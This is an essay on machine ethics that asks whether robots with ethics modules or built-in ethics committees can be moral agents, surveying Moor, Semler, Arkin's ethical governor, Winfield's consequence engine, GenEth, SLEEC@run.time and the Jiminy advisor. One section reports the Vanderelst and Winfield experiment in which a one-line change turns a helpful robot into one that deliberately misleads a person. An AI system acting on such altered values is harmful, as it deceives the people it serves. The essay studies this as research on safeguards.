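# Can robots with built-in ethics modules or ethics committees be moral agents?

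## What would make a machine a moral agent?

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. The standard example is an ordinary adult human. Researchers in machine ethics, a field that joins computer science and moral philosophy, study how to build machines that take moral considerations into account and whether such machines could be moral agents. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers describing 48 machines that incorporate some ethical theory, though some of the machines existed only as designs.

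Many writers call such a machine an "artificial moral agent". The label describes what engineers want the machine to do, but leaves open whether it has whatever makes a person answerable for her choices. Tolmeijer and colleagues avoid the label partly because people can reasonably dispute whether these systems are agents at all. The terms for the machine's components are more neutral. An ethics module is a component that evaluates, forbids or selects a machine's actions on ethical grounds. A built-in ethics committee is an ethics module with several parts, each representing a moral theory, a person with a stake in the outcome, or an invented persona.

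In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems, who study how robots should behave, describe a situation in which a robot would use such a component. Annie, an elderly woman, lives at home with an advanced care robot. Its main job is to keep her safe and well, which includes reminding her to take her medication. One day she refuses to take it, and the robot's duty of care conflicts with her privacy and autonomy. Suppose that Annie also asks the robot not to tell her doctor.

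The robot could, for example, remind Annie again, drop the matter or phone her doctor. An ethics module would check each option against rules or weighted duties and choose the best. A built-in ethics committee would have different parts assess the same options, perhaps one for Annie's wishes, one for her doctor's concerns and one for a general theory of right action, and combine their arguments or votes into a single decision.

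### Acting rightly, being responsible, being owed something

A robot could do the right thing by Annie without being a moral agent. To decide how the robot should behave, Vanderelst and Willems asked the public which responses a robot may make to a refusal, given various consequences for Annie's health. They reasoned that broad agreement would give designers a set of rules to build in. That seems a sensible way to choose what a robot does, but a much simpler device could follow the same rules, and nobody would think it had moral reasons for doing so.

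Public approval also depends on who is acting. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues ran four experiments, with 2,150 participants in total, on a harsher version of the case, in which a doctor orders a nurse to forcibly medicate a patient. Participants accepted forced medication more readily from a human nurse than from a robot nurse. They were also more accepting of nurses, human or robot, who respected the patient's wishes. If people judge the same act differently depending on who performs it, their approval of a robot's conduct is a poor measure of its agency.

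Responsibility takes more than having caused something. List (2021) points out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that a hurricane can do enormous damage without being to blame for it. It would also be a mistake to hold something responsible merely because no human is available to blame. List proposes three conditions for responsibility. The entity must be able to judge its options as permissible or impermissible and respond to those judgements. It must have the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to it. It must also have enough control to choose between them.

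Annie's robot could make a harmful choice just because its information was wrong. If a pharmacist had recorded her heart drug as a vitamin, and the robot could not check, keeping her secret might do terrible harm. The robot would not be to blame, and neither would a human carer in the same position.

List uses "moral agency" to mean only the capacity for normative judgement, and treats information and control as further conditions on responsibility. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines a moral agent as one that can act for moral reasons and can be responsible for its actions. The two usages are easy to reconcile, because a being may have the general capacity for responsibility and still lack the information or control that blame requires on a particular occasion. Semler also finds philosophers using "moral agent" for beings that morality makes demands on, for beings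 that handle moral matters competently, and for beings that deserve praise and blame, and these may not always be the same beings.

A moral patient, by contrast, is a being to which others can owe moral consideration. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) illustrates the difference with a bear that steals food from campers. Nobody can sensibly blame the bear, but a camper who tortured it for fun would wrong it, because it feels pain and has interests. The bear is therefore a moral patient but not a moral agent, while Annie is both.

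Philosophers have mostly assumed that the remaining combination, an agent that is not a patient, does not occur. On a view that many attribute to Kant, the agents and the patients are exactly the same beings. Animal ethicists added bears and other animals to the patients but still assumed that every agent is a patient. Formosa and colleagues suggest that a machine might be an exception. It might deliberate about Annie's request well enough to count as a limited moral agent, yet nobody could wrong it by switching it off, because it would experience nothing. Their suggestion assumes that only conscious beings are moral patients, which they concede needs more defence than they give it. But the suggestion is enough to show that whether Annie's robot can be held responsible for betraying her confidence is a separate question from whether anyone owes it anything.

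### Four kinds of ethical agent

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 article by the philosopher James Moor, presents a scale that machine ethicists often cite. The lowest level is ethical-impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. The robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar also qualify, since they reduce the exploitation of children as jockeys.

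Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples include a device that warns pilots when they are near the ground and a cash machine that checks a customer's funds before paying out. Some implicit agents are bad, such as a computer that sends spam because a virus has infected it.

An explicit ethical agent picks out the ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, works out what to do, and finds a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor had to use a fictional example, the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, whose brains carry three laws, beginning with a ban on harming humans. Full ethical agents can do all this and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the capacity of mental states to be about something. His main example is normal adult humans.

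Annie's flat could contain all four kinds of ethical agent. The clock that wakes her in time to take her tablet is an ethical-impact agent, and a dispenser that will not release a double dose is an implicit ethical agent. The robot that weighs her request for secrecy against her health might be an explicit ethical agent. Her doctor, who visits her at home, is a full ethical agent.

Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents and leave full ones to speculation. He also made the strong claim that explicit agents act *from* ethics and do not merely conform to it. Formosa and colleagues show how demanding this claim is by comparing two toasters that switch on a light when they are too hot to touch. The ordinary toaster's light comes on because a designer wired it that way, while the imaginary one's comes on because the toaster has deliberated about an obligation to warn people.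 Even the second toaster can only make toast and work a light. Formosa and colleagues would consider calling an explicit ethical agent a moral agent, in a limited sense, only if it could handle a rich range of new cases.

Tolmeijer and colleagues complain that Moor "does not actually define what a moral agent is". They give an aircraft's autopilot as an example of an implicit ethical agent, but note that it is debatable whether an autopilot is an agent at all. Their complaint seems right, and it matters most at the top of the scale. The lower steps track how large a part ethics plays in a machine's workings, but the last step adds three features of the human mind, and Moor doesn't explain why morality should need them. The scale therefore helps to classify Annie's robot, but gives little help in deciding whether any robot in that class is a moral agent.

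Tolmeijer and colleagues use the philosopher Kenneth Himma's definition of a moral agent. Himma defines an agent as something with intentional mental states that can lead to actions. A moral agent can also make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in clear cases. This definition depends heavily on words such as "free" and "understand", and people who disagree about whether machines can be moral agents will also disagree about what those words require.

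### What any agent needs

It helps to start with what makes something an agent of any kind. List gives three conditions for an intentional agent. It has states that represent how things are, which serve as beliefs. It has states that motivate it by encoding how it would like things to be, which serve as desires or goals. And it can act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in light of its beliefs. His example is a man who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen.

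Annie's robot seems to fit this description. Its memory records that her morning tablet is still in the tray, its software ranks her taking the tablet above her not taking it, and it rolls over to her and speaks.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that anything is an intentional system if people can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as a believer with goals. List requires more than predictive success. He counts such success as good evidence that a robot has the three kinds of feature, but holds that having them is what makes it an agent. He thinks sophisticated robots can meet these conditions. Formosa and colleagues deny that present AI systems do, arguing that other people fixed the systems' objectives in advance.

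Being an intentional agent in List's sense would not be enough to make the robot a moral agent. Many animals are intentional agents in this sense, but they are not moral agents. People can frighten a dog off the sofa, for example, but they cannot exchange justifications with it.

### What a moral agent needs besides

Semler offers the most usable list of what has to be added to a machine. She imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists setting out to build a robot that is a moral agent, and she names four capacities they would have to give it.

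A moral agent must first be capable of intentional action, in a richer form than a bacterium or a simple learning program is capable of. On the standard theory of action, an event is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. The robot's arm jamming and knocking the tablet to the floor is only an event, but withholding a call to the doctor to keep Annie's confidence would be an action if the robot has such mental states.

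A moral agent also needs moral concepts. Semler observes that toddlers act but are not moral agents, because they lack concepts such as wrongness. A moral agent must be able to tell a moral norm from a mere convention and apply its concepts flexibly, though it need not have a correct moral theory. For example, anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Likewise, a robot with the concept of betrayal should be able to apply it both to itself and to a doctor who gossips about Annie. Semler allows that some existing AI systems use moral words accurately, but she does not think this alone shows that they possess the concepts.

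Reasons-responsiveness is the ability to notice moral considerations, treat them as reasons, and change one's decision when they change. Semler takes it apart into three components:

- **Sensitivity.** The robot identifies morally relevant features of the situation as such, for instance that Annie has asked for secrecy and that skipping the drug may hurt her.
- **Recognition of reasons.** It counts her request *against* phoning the doctor. A system could tag the request as "privacy-related" and give it no weight at all.
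- **Regulative control.** It can weigh the competing reasons, and its decision would have been different had the reasons been different, say if Annie were confused or the drug were keeping her alive.

A person, too, may know that causing pain is a reason against an act and still be bad at recognizing pain in a face.

Last on the list is moral understanding, because a being could notice reasons, weigh them and act on them by following a rulebook without grasping why the rules are as they are. Here Semler borrows six tests from the philosopher Alison Hills. Suppose that telling the doctor really would be wrong, because Annie is clear-headed, spoke in confidence and risks nothing worse than a bad night. If the robot understands why it would be wrong, it can:

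1. follow that explanation when someone else gives it;
2. explain in its own words why telling would be wrong;
3. work out from those facts about Annie that telling would be wrong, or probably wrong;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as a neighbour who skips a sleeping pill and wants her son not to know;
5. start from the bare verdict about Annie and supply the right explanation;
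6. do the same for the neighbour.

The tests with the neighbour look the hardest to fake, since a designer could store Annie's case in advance together with a well-worded explanation.

### How far to trust the checklist

This standard is demanding, since a machine that fully met it would be doing much of what people expect of a thoughtful nurse. The standard can also be disputed on several grounds.

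Some philosophers want deeper understanding than Hills's tests measure. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor ask for a holistic, embodied grasp of moral life. Semler replies that most humans might fail such a test. Paulina Sliwa objects that using Hills's tests confuses understanding with the ability to put it into words. A nurse may know that breaking Annie's confidence would be wrong without being able to say why. If Sliwa is right, that nurse could fail the tests, and a machine that produces fluent explanations might pass too easily. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders think much looser criteria are enough.

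Others often add free will to the list. Moor answers that people worry about free will because humans have to overcome temptation and self-interest to act well, and engineers might build a robot without that struggle. Nobody says that a lack of free will stops a chess program from playing championship chess. This reply works if the issue is whether a robot could make good decisions about Annie. It does much less to show that the robot would deserve blame for a bad decision, since nobody blames a chess program for losing.

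Moral agency may also require emotion. Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody fully grasps what "morally wrong" means without moral emotions, and some theories of responsibility treat feelings as central. Semler admits that her account will not convince people who hold those theories.

The most common additional requirement is consciousness. Himma requires it, but Semler argues that none of her four capacities depends on it. They disagree about only one of the word's two senses. Semler takes the other, access consciousness, to be plainly necessary for moral agency. A mental state is access conscious if its content is available to other mental systems, such as memory and reasoning. If the record of Annie's refusal can feed into the robot's planning, speech and later recall, the robot has at least something like access consciousness.

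Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be in the state. The robot's sensors might register Annie's distress and its software might respond with great tact, even if there is nothing it is like to be that robot. Philosophers separate the two senses of consciousness with an imaginary creature called a zombie, which functions exactly as a human does but has no experience. It would scream and pull its hand away from a hot stove without feeling pain.

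The zombie also shows that "human-like moral agent" can mean two things. It can mean an agent with the same abilities as an adult human, one that acts, uses moral concepts, responds to reasons and understands them as well as a person does. A zombie nurse at Annie's bedside would be human-like in this sense by definition. The phrase can also mean an agent with the same inner life, one that feels torn over Annie's request and sorry if the choice turns out badly. The zombie has no such feelings. Moor's full ethical agent must be human-like in both senses, whereas a robot could pass every item on Semler's checklist and be human-like only in the first.

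## How does an ethics module inside a robot decide what to do?

Engineers have tried three main kinds of ethics module. The first blocks forbidden actions, the second simulates the outcome of each possible action and picks the least harmful action, and the third applies a principle that a program learned from ethicists' verdicts. The best-known examples appeared between 2006 and 2014, and a care robot from 2026 shows what has changed since.

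### A filter that vetoes

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a filter for armed robots and called it an ethical governor. Its constraints come from the laws of war and from rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) puts each constraint in logical form so that a computer can check whether a proposed action would violate it.

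Suppose the robot's planning software proposes firing at a vehicle. The governor, a separate program, intercepts the command before the weapon can act on it and checks it against the constraints, including the requirement that force be proportionate. If the command fails this check, the governor blocks it and notifies the planning software, which looks for another plan. The governor also warns the human operator about the possible violation.

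Arkin and colleagues demonstrated a prototype, although the roboticists Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) class Arkin's work as simulation rather than a test on physical robots. Arkin thought the idea would also work in gentler settings, and in an interview with Robohub he mentioned an "intervening" governor that his team had developed for health care. In Annie's flat, for example, a governor could stop the robot from giving her a double dose.

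A veto helps much less when every option looks bad. Scheutz shows this in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* by trying to repair a simple veto step by step. If the veto blocks an action, the robot may do nothing, which can also be wrong. The designer could forbid doing nothing too and have the robot take the best action still allowed, but sometimes every action is forbidden. The robot could then fall back on its ordinary ranking of actions, but that ranking may have little to do with morality. For example, the robot might call for help but leave a badly wounded person lying there because carrying him would use too much energy.

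Scheutz also describes a care robot whose patient wakes in terrible pain and asks for medication. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving any, but the connection is down. The medication would be harmless, so the robot must either break a rule or let the patient suffer needlessly. Arkin's governor suits weapons better than it would suit this robot, because a weapon can usually hold its fire until a human responds, while a carer often can't wait.

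### A simulator that looks ahead

In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield and his co-authors Blum and Liu gave a robot a "consequence engine", which simulates the robot and its surroundings while the robot moves. The engine tries out each possible next action in the simulation and estimates how dangerous the result would be for the robot and for anyone nearby.

In one example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground. Danger is scored from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a slow collision scores 4.

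| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human, who doesn't fall in |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that leaves the human in least danger. In this case, it moves ahead and to the right to keep the human out of the hole, even though this means a collision.

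Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H stood in for the human. The "hole" was a 60 cm square that existed only in software, and H could not detect it. Twice a second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves for A, projecting each one ten seconds ahead.

On its own, A reached its goal without entering the hole. In every run of the next trial, H drove straight toward the hole, and A left its route and cut across H's path. This triggered H's collision avoidance, which turned H away, and A then continued to its goal.

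The team then added a second stand-in human, H2, so that two "humans" headed for the hole at about the same time. In the 33 runs reported in *On internal models part 2* (Winfield, 2014), A saved one "human" in 16 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 it saved neither, even though there was time to save one.

Winfield's explanation is that A sometimes "dithers". It would start towards one robot, detect the danger to the other, turn, and arrive too late for either. The engine recalculated every half-second, and nothing in it committed A to a rescue it had begun. Even the successes depended a lot on luck. No two runs began in exactly the same way, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly earlier, and A went to that robot.

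The team had deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists should write it and wanted to see how a balanced dilemma would affect the robot. Even "pick one at random and stick to it" would probably have saved somebody in most of the 14 failures. The result therefore shows that predicting harm is only part of making a decision, not that simulation is a hopeless basis for ethics. When a reader of his blog objected that the robot had no mind to change, Winfield agreed that he had used human language too freely, but maintained that the robot had changed its decision.

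The set-up was also very simple. The simulation ran on a laptop, overhead cameras tracked the robots, and the team programmed the layout of the arena in advance, so A could not have coped if somebody had moved the hole. Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, a philosopher who read the paper, concluded that the robot could attend to one kind of moral consideration, consequences. Winfield quotes her in his Robohub article *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). This would be a serious limitation for Annie's robot. A simulator might predict what happens to her heart if she misses a tablet, but breaking a confidence wouldn't cause a collision or a fall for it to predict.

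### A principle learned from verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a machine that could handle conflicts between duties. They started from the idea of a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Philosophers can list such duties fairly easily, but they find it much harder to state exactly when one outweighs another. So the Andersons asked ethicists to judge particular cases and had a program work out a principle that fit their judgments.

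One of the Andersons' examples is almost the same as Annie's case. A doctor has prescribed medication that will make a patient a little more comfortable, the patient refuses it when reminded, and the system must decide whether to notify an overseer. In a simplified version of how the system learns, with invented numbers, each action gets a score from −2 to +2 on each duty.

- **Annie refuses her heart drug.** Phoning the doctor scores +2 on preventing harm and −1 on respecting her autonomy. Staying silent scores −2 and +1. Phoning is therefore 4 points better on harm and 2 points worse on autonomy. The ethicists say the robot should phone.
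- **Annie refuses a tablet that only makes her more comfortable.** Both actions score 0 on preventing harm, and phoning is again 2 points worse on autonomy. The ethicists say the robot should stay silent.

The program begins with the most general principle, "always phone". The second verdict contradicts it, so the program narrows it to "phone if doing so is at least 1 point better on preventing harm", which fits both verdicts. If the ethicists then said that the robot should keep quiet about a slight risk, the program would raise the threshold. This technique, called inductive logic programming, makes the principle only as specific as the verdicts require.

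Anderson, Anderson and Armen tried this approach in a program called MedEthEx, on a type of medical dilemma with three duties and 18 possible combinations of scores. Verdicts on four cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest. The Andersons later built a more general tool, GenEth, to draw out principles in conversation with ethicists. In their paper *GenEth*, they argue that a consensus of ethicists should determine the principles that guide machines. A panel of ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. The Andersons have also used GenEth to develop a principle for a small humanoid robot in elder care.

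The agreement is good, but humans had already made many of the moral judgments. Somebody has to decide whether phoning the doctor counts against Annie's autonomy, and by how much. Once the case is a row of numbers, the remaining problem is fairly small. The approach has an advantage over Winfield's, because the principle can give weight to things other than physical danger, and anyone can read it and object to it.

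### A care robot from 2026

A recent system, SLEEC@run.time, relies on rules that people write by hand. The first part of the name stands for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine such rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. Each rule has a default and may have a series of exceptions. The one for exercise sessions goes roughly like this:

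- If the patient is not exercising, wait a minute and show the next exercise,
- unless she did too few repetitions, in which case encourage her,
- unless the robot has already encouraged her, in which case ask her on the screen how she wants to go on,
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session, tell her so and alert the nurse.

The order of the conditions matters because the software reaches an exception only if the conditions before it hold. A patient who completes every repetition but hurts her knee would get the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they expect the robot's ordinary software to deal with severe physical problems. Still, a sensible-looking rule like this can go wrong in a case it doesn't quite fit.

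While the robot works, one program turns sensor readings into conditions, such as counting a room at 26 °C or above as too warm. Another applies the rules to work out what the robot must do, and the resulting tasks override its existing plans. Unlike Arkin's governor, which mostly stops actions, this module also orders them. People can replace the rules while the system is running.

To validate the rules, the team interviewed four computing researchers who had published on SLEEC rules, chosen for convenience. These experts found the rules generally clear and correct, and the team revised the rules after they suggested several improvements. They disagreed about a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without her consent. Two thought the rule protected her autonomy, while another thought it merely reflected the law, and the team agreed with the latter. The interviews are a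 reasonable check on how well the rules are written, but a much weaker check on whether the rules are right for people with diabetes. On that question, I would give more weight to the views of nurses and patients.

The module enforced its rules correctly in all 750 test cases. The team generated the cases with random conditions and worked out in advance what the rules required in each. The module took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, so a patient would not notice the delay. Much larger sets of rules slowed it down, since evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses.

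However, those tests used simulated conditions, so they show that the module applies its rules correctly when its inputs are accurate, but not that a robot can tell a distressed patient from a tired one. The trial on a real humanoid robot, ARI, demonstrated only the exercise rule, and that version could not yet handle time limits such as the one-minute wait.

### Where these machines stand on Moor's scale

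None of these machines is a full ethical agent in Moor's sense, and their builders don't claim that they are. It is harder to say whether they are explicit ethical agents or only implicit ones. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe explicit agents as machines whose normative premises can be found directly in their programming or reasoning, and all four systems fit that description. Moor also expects an explicit agent to resolve conflicts between principles in a variety of situations.

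By that standard, the governor is closer to an implicit agent. It resembles Moor's cash machine, although its constraints are far more complex. When it finds a conflict, it returns the problem to the planner and the operator.

In the Robohub article, Winfield classes his own robot as an explicit agent because it simulates consequences and applies an ethical rule to them. He also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it has to follow that rule and cannot justify its choices afterwards. He uses "zombie" more loosely than philosophers do, since his robot is nothing like a functional copy of a human. Classing it as an explicit agent seems generous, because the robot recognizes only one kind of danger and had no reasonable way to resolve the one conflict the team gave it.

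The Andersons' systems are the strongest candidates for explicit agents, because their principles are designed to weigh conflicting duties. But each principle covers a narrow domain. SLEEC@run.time handles a wider range of situations, but its designers resolved the conflicts themselves when they wrote the exceptions. They noted beside each rule whether it served dignity, autonomy or privacy, but the program that runs on the robot contains only conditions and required actions. I would therefore put SLEEC@run.time on the border between implicit and explicit agents.

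### Changing one line

All of these modules keep the machine's values where an engineer can find and change them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, show how easily such a change can be a bad one. They imagine a woman playing a shell game against a swindler, with a robot assistant called Walter that can see where the ball is. They then built a version of the game with two humanoid robots, each 60 cm tall, one playing the woman and the other playing Walter. Two positions on the floor replaced the cups, and only Walter knew which one was right.

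About once a second, Walter's software predicted which position the "woman" was heading for and considered five actions: do nothing, go to the left or right position, or point to the left or right position. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action, and scored the outcome for each of them with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the robot's final distance from the wrong position. The score is close to 0 for a robot that ends up at the wrong position and close to 1 for one that ends up well away from it. The software then chose the action with the highest total value, provided the best and worst actions differed enough.

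The three experiments differed in one line of code, the one that defined this total value.

- **Ethical robot.** The value was the woman's score. When she headed for the wrong position, Walter waved and pointed to the right one. When she was already going the right way, it left her alone.
- **Competitive robot.** The value was Walter's own score. It went to the right position itself and ignored what she was doing.
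- **Aggressive robot.** The value was the woman's score with a minus sign in front. When she was heading for the right position, Walter pointed to the wrong one. When she was already going wrong, it did nothing.

The aggressive robot gained nothing from this. These were small demonstrations, with three runs shown for each set-up, and the stand-in for the woman was programmed to go wherever Walter pointed. A real person might stop trusting Walter after one bad tip. But the main point doesn't depend on the number of runs, because anyone can see from the code that adding a minus sign makes the robot choose the worst action instead of the best.

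Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent the misuse of ethical robots. A robot could check its rules against a secure server and shut down if they didn't match, but Vanderelst and Winfield doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They want regulation, and they hold that robots are tools and that humans remain responsible for their behaviour.

### Do swappable values belong to the machine?

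The experiments also suggest an argument against moral agency. If anyone can reverse Walter's values by editing a line of code, and the rest of Walter works as before, then helpfulness was a setting that somebody chose and never really Walter's own value.

Vanderelst and Winfield stress that the abilities a robot needs to help people are also the ones it would need to harm them. If this part of the argument counted against robots being moral agents, it would count against humans too. A good nurse and a good con artist both need to know what people want, fear and believe, and that doesn't stop nurses from being moral agents.

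Human values can be altered from outside too. A brain injury can make a gentle person callous, and indoctrination can turn a tolerant person into a fanatic. If values that others can change don't belong to the one who has them, then humans don't own theirs either. How easy the change is doesn't seem to matter either. If a surgeon invented a device that could reverse the kindness of Annie's doctor at the press of a button, the doctor's kindness would still be her own.

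I think the argument would be better if it focused on what surrounds the value. If somebody made Annie's doctor enjoy her patients' pain, the new desire would clash with her memories, her friendships, her beliefs about what patients deserve and her sense of who she is. She might be horrified and seek help. Indoctrination usually has to change what people believe and whom they trust as well. The minus sign in Walter's code clashes with nothing, because no other part of the software bears on whether it is bad for the woman to lose. The software still generates and predicts actions exactly as it did before.

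An injury can be as abrupt as an edit, and people often doubt that what someone does after such an injury is fully her own doing. So the same standard can apply to humans and machines: a value belongs to an agent to the extent that it is connected with the rest of what the agent believes and cares about. The doctor's original kindness meets that standard, but Walter's original helpfulness doesn't, because the rest of the software supported it no more than it supported the malice that replaced it. This counts against Walter, and probably against the other modules described here, but it leaves open whether someone could build a machine with better-connected values.

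### Values without a module

A large language model, a neural network trained on text to predict and produce language, has no single line of code that contains its values. Its tendency to discourage cruelty or refuse a dangerous request comes from training that adjusted an enormous number of numerical settings in the same network that produces its grammar and recipes. Developers can change its moral dispositions by training it further, and a user can sometimes shift its behaviour with an instruction, but the model has no obvious equivalent of Walter's minus sign.

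That makes the argument from swappable values harder to apply, but it doesn't show that the model's values are its own. Values can be spread through a system and hard to remove without being connected to the rest of it in the right way. For the values to be the model's own, its judgement about whether cruelty is wrong would have to affect its other judgements, as the doctor's does.

A more practical reason to avoid putting all of a machine's ethics in one place is that ordinary decisions can raise moral questions without being marked as ethical. Scheutz gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up while a cat is sitting on it, and the cat leaps off in fright and sprains its ankle. A module that checked only decisions marked as ethical would not have checked the decision to start cleaning. This is one reason Scheutz wants moral competence built deeply into a robot's whole architecture.

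Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *(No) Separation of Concerns* about AI agents that write software. An agent that adds a feature to a program may also decide how long to keep users' data and whether blind users can read the new screen. These look like technical details, and a human may approve them without noticing that the agent made a choice. Cheong and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns can't be separated into their own module. Their conclusion is about how software teams should work, so it supports a claim about the design of artificial minds only by analogy.

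Cheong and colleagues also leave some room for modules. Developers already write ethical instructions into the files that configure these agents, but the researchers say nobody knows whether the agents follow them. The researchers therefore suggest automatic checks that block unacceptable code before it is used, with a human deciding whatever the checks can't cover. This is much like Arkin's governor, applied to a system whose dispositions nobody can read from a list.

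## How would an ethics committee inside a machine reach a decision?

Each of those modules works from one set of values, which somebody has to choose. The choice is awkward because people, including moral philosophers, disagree about which ethical theory is right. A designer who installs a single theory takes a side on behalf of everyone the machine affects.

Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, use a well-known puzzle on which four ethical theories split evenly. A train's brakes have failed and it is heading for five people. An automatic control system could switch it to another track, where it would kill one maintenance worker. Utilitarianism, which favours whatever does most for everyone's happiness or preferences, recommends switching. So does egoism on behalf of the railway company, because one death makes a less damaging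 headline than five. On Rautenbach and Keet's reading, Kant's ethics forbids switching because it treats the worker as a mere means, and an ethics based on the Ten Commandments forbids it because it is killing.

Their remedy is a standard format for describing ethical theories, so that a machine can switch to the theory of whoever it acts for. This suits the owner, but the machine also affects other people. Bogosian (2017), in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*, proposed instead that designers make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality. One way to do this is to let several moral views influence each decision. The *Moral Uncertainty* section of the AI Safety Book, a textbook, suggests that AI systems could simulate a "moral parliament" whose members represent important moral views or stakeholders.

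### Two senses of "ad hoc"

People sometimes call such a committee "ad hoc", which can mean that it convenes for one case, as a hospital might call together a nurse, a lawyer and a chaplain to discuss one difficult patient. It can also mean that designers assembled the committee for a particular purpose. The members that suit Annie's care robot would make little sense in a content filter.

Most designs for an ethics committee inside a machine are ad hoc in two senses, including the newer ones in which language models serve as the members. The committee meets case by case, so something has to trigger each meeting, and nothing would have triggered one for the cat on the vacuum cleaner. Designers also choose the members for a particular purpose, which raises the question of why they chose those members and not others. The older designs are easier to follow because every step is explicit.

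### A committee that argues

The most detailed of these proposals is the Jiminy advisor, named after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) want a machine to consider everyone with a stake in its behaviour, such as its manufacturer, its users and the legal system. The machine can't consult these stakeholders each time it has to decide, so an engineer collects their norms in advance.

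A norm here is a rule with a condition. Some norms impose obligations ("if the device collects data, protect its users' privacy"), and some grant permissions, which are exceptions to obligations. Others establish that one thing counts as another. For example, a signature in the right place counts as a contract.

The machine first checks whether the situation meets the condition of any relevant norm. If it doesn't, the ordinary software carries on. If it does, and all the stakeholders' norms recommend the same action, no argument is needed. For example, a system that detects smoke in a hospital can sound the alarm if all the stakeholders' norms recommend it.

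When norms conflict, Jiminy turns them into arguments, each of which applies one or more norms to facts to reach a conclusion. Liao and colleagues reject both majority rule and a fixed order in which, say, the law always overrides the user. One argument attacks another if its conclusion conflicts with something the other argument relies on or concludes. The program then looks for sets of arguments in which no member attacks another, and any outside argument that attacks a member is itself attacked by a member. If it finds two such sets with incompatible obligations, it has a dilemma and moves on to a further step.

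Liao and colleagues' main example is a smart speaker in a Norwegian home that overhears evidence of a grave danger to society. These are the norms:

| Stakeholder | If... | then... |
|---|---|---|
| User | the speaker collects data | protect users' privacy |
| User | the data reveal a grave threat | report it to the authorities |
| Manufacturer | the data reveal a grave threat | collect data without asking permission |
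| Manufacturer | the company has registered in Norway | it counts as doing business there |
| Law | the company made the speaker | the speaker must comply with the law |
| Law | the company does business in Norway | comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law |

The program goes through up to four steps.

1. **It takes each stakeholder separately.** The law's norms require compliance with the law, and the manufacturer's require collecting data without permission. The user's two norms conflict with each other. Privacy wins because, in this example, the privacy argument attacks the reporting argument but not the other way round. The three stakeholders now have three incompatible demands.
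2. **It puts all the arguments together.** Some arguments now knock out others, and two sets remain. In one, the speaker collects data without permission and reports the threat. In the other, it protects privacy.
3. **It puts all the norms together.** Norms from different stakeholders can now form a single argument. The manufacturer's norm establishes that the company does business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires it to comply with the GDPR. Neither stakeholder's norms could have produced this argument alone. Here it makes things worse, because there are now three sets to choose from.
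4. **It ranks the stakeholders.** Jiminy has its own rules for this, which depend on the context. Because the speaker collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. Because there is a grave threat, the law also outranks the user. (Without a threat, the user would outrank the law.) Only one set survives, and the speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat.

The third step can also settle a dispute. In a variant of the example, the law has no GDPR norm, but it permits a company doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy. The manufacturer's norm shows that this permission applies. Permissions override obligations in this system, so the permission defeats the privacy argument. The speaker then complies with the law and reports the threat, and no one has to rank the stakeholders.

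### How much the arguing settles

This procedure has advantages over counting votes. One good argument can defeat several bad ones, and a change in the facts can change the result. The machine can also explain its decision. The speaker could tell its owner that it rejected the privacy argument because that argument conflicts with the law, which takes priority when there is a grave threat. Liao and colleagues also prevent a stakeholder from using its own disputed reading of the facts to raise its rank.

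But the decision depends a lot on what the designers put in before the arguing starts, such as the ranking rules. Liao and colleagues take these rules as given and say only that their source will vary with the field of use.

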